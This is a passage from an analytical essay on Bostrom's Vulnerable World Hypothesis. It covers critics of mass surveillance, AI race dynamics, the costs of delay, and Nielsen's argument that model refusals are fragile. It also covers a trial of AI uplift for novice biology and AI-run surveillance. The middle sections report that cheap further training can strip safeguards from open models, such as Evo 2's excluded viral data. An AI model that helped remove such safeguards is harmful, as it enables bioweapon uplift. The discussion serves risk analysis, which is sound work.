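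Nielsen's evidence that this might be possible is that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done individuals much less harm. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so there should be easy improvements to make. The Apple comparison is weak support, because Apple cannot arrest people, as a system for preventive policing would have to. Nielsen also says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to introduce. Independent oversight looks more promising, and Bostrom's safeguard of requiring several parties' permission is a version of it.

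### State power and protective progress

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends political liberty and scientific progress against what he takes to be Bostrom's conclusion. He argues that people would have to give up Enlightenment values if even a small credence in the hypothesis required controlling everyone on Earth. He responds that state power is itself a danger and that progress produces protection as well as threats.

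The history of nuclear weapons supports him on state power. States had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, while no other group is believed to have ever had one. A defender of Bostrom can reply that other groups lack these weapons because they are hard to make, which an "easy nukes" discovery would change. The record is still a good reason not to treat states as neutral guardians. Ćirković's suggestion that totalitarian states produce some of their own would-be destroyers would strengthen the case if it could be shown to be true.

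The argument from progress depends on timing. One reader objected that Tabarrok treats people as safe once they have discovered an antidote along with the black ball, although discovering a technology is very different from having it in use. The objection is strong because one person can release a germ, but a vaccine has to reach billions. A vaccine that fully protected more than 85 per cent of the world's population would keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold for devastation even if the germ killed everyone else, but only if people received it in time.

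Progress can nonetheless make surveillance unnecessary for some threats. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* listed very good vaccines, protective equipment and genetic improvements to the immune system as other ways to deal with a biological black ball. These would not help against a bomb, but they weaken the case for watching everyone to the extent that biology is the most likely source of a black ball.

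Another early critic, David Manheim (2018), doubted that a single invention was the right thing to worry about. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, he proposed a "Fragile World Hypothesis", according to which a certain kind of complexity can itself be a source of risk. If so, a worldwide surveillance system could add to the danger, because so much else would come to depend on it. He also argued that people pay more attention to simple, vivid scenarios than to many interacting failures. His objection complements Bostrom's hypothesis rather than refuting it, since a world could be both vulnerable and fragile.

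### Does Bostrom recommend surveillance?

Many of these critics write as though Bostrom wants to build the system he describes, but his defenders say he only analyses it. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay insisted that Bostrom claims surveillance is necessary only if a black ball lets one malicious person cause a pandemic that kills billions. Tabarrok answered that the paper is "overall unclear" on the point.

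The best evidence for the critics is a box headed "Policy Implications" near the top of the 2019 paper. According to the box, a general ability to deal with inventions that suddenly put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention arrives. This covers more than one kind of pandemic, so the commenter's reading is too narrow. The Aeon essay ends with a call for readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Another critic noted that Bostrom published in a policy journal and made turnkey totalitarianism a centrepiece of public interviews.

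However, Bostrom states that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. In the boxed sentence, he describes what a general capacity would require without recommending that the world acquire one, and in the same box he recommends narrower measures for partial protection. He also scales the reason for surveillance to the probability of the hypothesis, so a reader who thinks the hypothesis is improbable would have only a weak reason to support surveillance. This too conflicts with Tabarrok's reading.

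Bostrom therefore does not recommend building the High-tech Panopticon. But his paper does more than analyse, because he says his argument should make people more favourable to stronger policing and global governance than they would otherwise have been, though he does not say by how much.

Some critics think this distinction matters less than how people will read the paper. One forum commenter counted six sentences on how such surveillance or a powerful global institution could go wrong, and thought that was far too few for an article offering policy implications. The commenter wanted the paper either to be plainly labeled as philosophy or to seriously discuss the history of totalitarian surveillance. The count leaves out Bostrom's later discussion of turnkey totalitarianism, but the complaint is reasonable, because officials may read the box and skip the qualifications fourteen pages later.

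### The reception of the article and the paper

There are few recorded responses to Piper's article. Hanson noted that Vox had quoted him but did not comment on how Piper used the quotation. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter praised the article for its nuance and its understanding of effective altruism, though this praise came from a friendly source, since Piper belonged to the same movement. The article's most visible later use is in the main online encyclopedia entry on the hypothesis, which cites it ten times and Bostrom's journal paper eight times. Piper's article has probably introduced many readers to the idea.

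While the paper was still a draft, the same commenter had warned that the media would report the High-tech Panopticon as a policy recommendation and suggested making the section drier, but Bostrom kept the vignette. Another commenter was becoming slightly less worried because they had seen only one article about the paper, a nuanced one in the *Financial Times*.

The warning came true in April 2019, the month Bostrom discussed the paper at the TED conference. Futurism's headline was "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". Business Insider was a little more careful and said that the philosopher thought mass surveillance "might be" the only way. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, ran a similar headline. All three left out that Bostrom's argument holds only if the world is in fact vulnerable.

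RealClearBooks' *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), a repost of a WIRED interview from May, by contrast, introduced the paper as a broader look at how technology could devastate civilization and did not mention surveillance in its headline. Piper's headline had exaggerated in a different way, by presenting the danger as rising, but her article treated surveillance as a proposal with serious problems.

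## What the argument implies for AI risk

In December 2018, a month after her article on Bostrom's paper, Piper published another Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. She writes that many AI researchers, along with prominent figures at Oxford and UC Berkeley, believe that advanced AI systems, "if deployed carelessly, could end all life on earth". If developers deployed such a system because they overlooked the danger, the vulnerability would be Type-0 in Bostrom's categories. If they saw the danger but accepted it because of competition, it would be Type-2a.

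AI could also help people find or use other black balls, and it could make the surveillance Bostrom describes much cheaper. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others.

### A race that careful developers could lose

In a note to the 2019 version of the paper, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world case with the same structure as his example of the bomb project, which risks igniting the atmosphere for fear of Hitler. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The developer could face this choice even if it were sincere about safety and nobody wanted a catastrophe.

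Simple algebra shows when the leader in an AI race would reduce the risk of catastrophe by launching early. Suppose the leader thinks that launching now carries a risk a of catastrophe, that more safety work would cut this to a′, and that a rival would launch at a higher risk b. If q is the chance that the rival launches first while the leader waits, the total risk from waiting is qb + (1 − q)a′. Waiting is safer as long as q is below (a − a′)/(b − a′). With a at 10 per cent, a′ at 2 per cent and b at 30 per cent, the leader should wait unless q is above about 29 per cent. If the rival's launch would be no riskier than the leader's, so that b is also 10 per cent, launching early never reduces the risk.

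The leader's opinion of its rivals therefore matters a great deal, and it could easily be wrong. Suppose two developers can each launch now at a risk of 10 per cent, or wait until the risk falls to 2 per cent. Each believes that if it waits, the other has a 40 per cent chance of launching first, at a risk of 30 per cent. Waiting then appears to carry a risk of 13.2 per cent, so both rush, even though the risk would have been 2 per cent if both had waited. This calculation leaves out money and prestige, which would make them hurry even more.

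If a developer pauses for less time than its lead, there is little risk that a rival will overtake it. A short voluntary pause by a leading company would therefore be little evidence against Bostrom's note. A pause long enough for a rival to overtake would be stronger evidence, but few companies seem likely to attempt one.

An agreement among rival developers would be more useful than one company's restraint, if the right companies joined and it bound them to wait. Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is global governance, because he is mostly thinking of states. But AI developers are companies, and ordinary national law could restrain a race between two American companies. Only the international part of the race needs something like a treaty. To find out how large that part is, one would want to know how far the best developers in one country could slow down before those in another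 caught up.

A race between a few rich developers may also be only the first stage. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) expects the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be extremely expensive but thinks cheap versions would probably follow. The danger would then look more like Type-1, where anyone can cause the disaster, and an agreement between the original competitors would no longer be enough to prevent it.

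### What delay costs

Slowing down also has drawbacks, and Bostrom begins an argument about them in another note to his paper. He describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is already losing value at a significant rate. People who care a lot about those alive today might accept it because ageing kills so many people whom more advanced technology might save. On that view, the harm from natural causes could outweigh the danger from new inventions.

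Bostrom gives no figures, but a rough calculation can illustrate the comparison. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of a population of 8 billion. If we assume, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, and count only people alive now, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's minimum for devastation, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 5 points.

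On the same assumptions, a month's delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction would be even smaller if superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, or if we also counted future generations. The bleeding world is therefore a good argument against very long delays that achieve little, but a weak one against short delays that developers use well. How developers use a delay matters more than how long it lasts, and no one yet has a good measure of how much risk a month of safety work removes.

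### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Nielsen is a physicist who wrote an online textbook on neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then declined further involvement. In late November, the blogger nescio13 reported in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026) that Nielsen had taken the textbook offline a few days earlier. Nielsen thinks discussions of AI risk focus too much on whether machines will escape human control. He worries mainly about the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it.

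In Nielsen's central example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a dangerous virus and help release it. A system that only obeys its user would do so. The usual answer is that developers will train the system to refuse. Nielsen accepts that they have had some success with this, but he doubts it can last because many people would want a system without those limits. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a restricted system, and some open-source groups and idealists value the free pursuit of truth for its own sake.

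Removing the limits can also be cheap. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars further training an openly available language model, which made it much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. A more recent example is Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on sequences from about 128,000 genomes. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. As a result, the model performs extremely badly when asked for viruses that infect people. But the developers released the model and its training code, and warned that further training might undo the protection.

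Nielsen thinks someone could almost certainly restore the knowledge that the developers removed from Evo 2, and do so quickly. He infers this from the developers' warning and from what happened with language models, and does not report a test on Evo 2 itself. Either way, companies have a legitimate commercial reason to restore that knowledge, because gene therapy uses modified viruses to carry genes into human cells.

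Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want and refuse what is unsafe. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches "safe" for fire. Societies leave matches much as they are and control fire with building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades. By Nielsen's figures, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion it lost to fire. Making the world safe for superintelligence would likewise require changes far outside the AI companies, and there is little market incentive to pay for them.

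Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work makes matters worse. In his view, training on human ratings made ChatGPT more polite and acceptable to the public, and its success helped set off the race to superintelligence. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Early warnings about AI may also have increased the risk. In his 2023 notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen writes that they seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to found what became the leading companies.

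The best reply is that a well-aligned AI could refuse to develop any technology that human institutions could not yet handle, and could help build defences. People have sometimes recognized such dangers early, so a superintelligence presumably could too. One of Nielsen's own examples, mirror bacteria, supports this. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize them. In 2024, many of the researchers pursuing the basic science publicly abandoned it and explained the danger in *Science*.

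In that example, a few dozen people could make a difference by stopping because the field was small and the work was difficult. The reply depends on those conditions. If thousands of groups had capable AI systems, a refusal by the best-behaved systems would not stop the others. Defence could still work, but only if it reached the public before the weapon did.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague, raises the case of a singleton, a single superintelligent system that comes to dominate all the others. Alignment would matter most in this case, because everything would depend on that system's goals. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies already have strong reasons to pursue. I think Byrnes is right about the singleton itself. But a singleton able to suppress every dangerous project would be another form of Bostrom's global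 governance, with the same risk of tyranny, so alignment would solve the problem only in combination with an enormous concentration of power.

Control also matters because an AI that already ran factories, robots and power grids could deprive people of food and electricity without discovering any new weapon. Nielsen says he is not dismissing rogue AI, which he treats as a special case of too much concentrated power. That classification is reasonable, but preventing rogue AI still requires work on the AI systems themselves.

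His claim about alignment and speed is the hardest part of the argument to test, because testing it requires a comparison with a world in which companies had done less alignment work. In that world, the companies might have found other ways to make their products acceptable. His claim about fragile safeguards is much easier to check. Researchers can try to remove the safeguards from each new open model and record how much it costs.

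### Can AI already help a novice?

Nielsen is writing about superintelligence, but researchers can test part of his argument with existing models. If AI is lowering the skill needed for a biological attack, untrained people should do better in a laboratory with its help. Such a result would begin to answer Hanson's complaint that nobody has shown a rise in the damage individuals can do.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether help from mid-2025 AI models affected how 153 novices performed biology tasks in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test of what a model knows, because laboratory work involves practical skills that a correct written answer does not supply.

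However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If it had two equal groups, and AI help doubled the share of novices who finished from 10 to 20 per cent, it would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

The trial could provide even less evidence about rare successes, which matter most for a weapon that needs to work only once. If one would-be attacker in 10,000 could succeed alone, and AI raised this to one in 1,000, the expected number of successes among the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would rise from 0.8 to 8. Yet a group of 76 novices with AI help would have no successes about 93 per cent of the time. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find one and avoid attracting attention.

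The result is therefore only weak evidence against a Type-1 vulnerability in mid-2025, and it cannot show what newer models can do. A larger trial with current models would help, especially if it included people with some training and the models had no safeguards. It should also record partial progress, because help with the hardest step could matter well before novices can complete every step.

### AI as the watcher

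Bostrom's hypothetical budget for the High-tech Panopticon would allow roughly one officer on duty for every 300 people. For a world of 8 billion, that means about 80 million eight-hour shifts a day. If software did the watching and raised one false alarm a day for every 1,000 people, officers would have 8 million false alarms to check. At half an hour each, that would take about 500,000 shifts a day, 1/160 of the earlier figure.

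The saving depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. With one false alarm per person per day, the officers would need to work 500 million shifts, about six times as many as before. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the software on continuous video of everyone. Still, a government could benefit without anything like Bostrom's full system. It could start with messages, payments and existing cameras, which produce much less data.

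Cheap monitoring would also make abuse easier. A secret police force with a large staff has to recruit, pay and trust many people, some of whom may leak information or refuse orders. Replacing most of them with software would remove some of that resistance. It would also weaken Caplan's hope that totalitarian regimes fail when they run short of committed successors, since a regime would need fewer committed people.

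Nielsen thinks surveillance has often been important in making dangerous technologies safer, and he cites aviation and nuclear safety as examples. But he doesn't want safety to depend on trusting the authorities, and would prefer systems designed to limit what the people doing the surveillance can learn. One such tool is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data that stays encrypted. A company could use it to check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the order. Another is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which could let nuclear inspectors confirm a fact about a warhead without learning how it works.

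These examples are encouraging because each system is limited to one narrow question. A freedom tag would have to recognize any preparation for mass destruction, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so it is hard to see how a designer could limit it in the same way. Nielsen says surveillance with humane values built in is not possible with current understanding.

It would also be hard to show that the system was reliable. To have an even chance of stopping all 8,000 attackers, it could miss no more than one in 11,500. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 34,500 realistic staged plots without a single miss. Even then, the result would hold only for plots like the staged ones, and real attackers would try different methods.

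Nielsen suggests working on beneficial surveillance and getting safe AI as a consequence, because efforts to build provably safe AI help only if good actors are the ones who build it. How many people a government would need to watch depends partly on how much superintelligence costs to build. As long as the strongest systems need enormous resources, inspectors could concentrate on a few companies and state projects. If superintelligence became cheap, as Nielsen expects, they would have to watch almost everyone.
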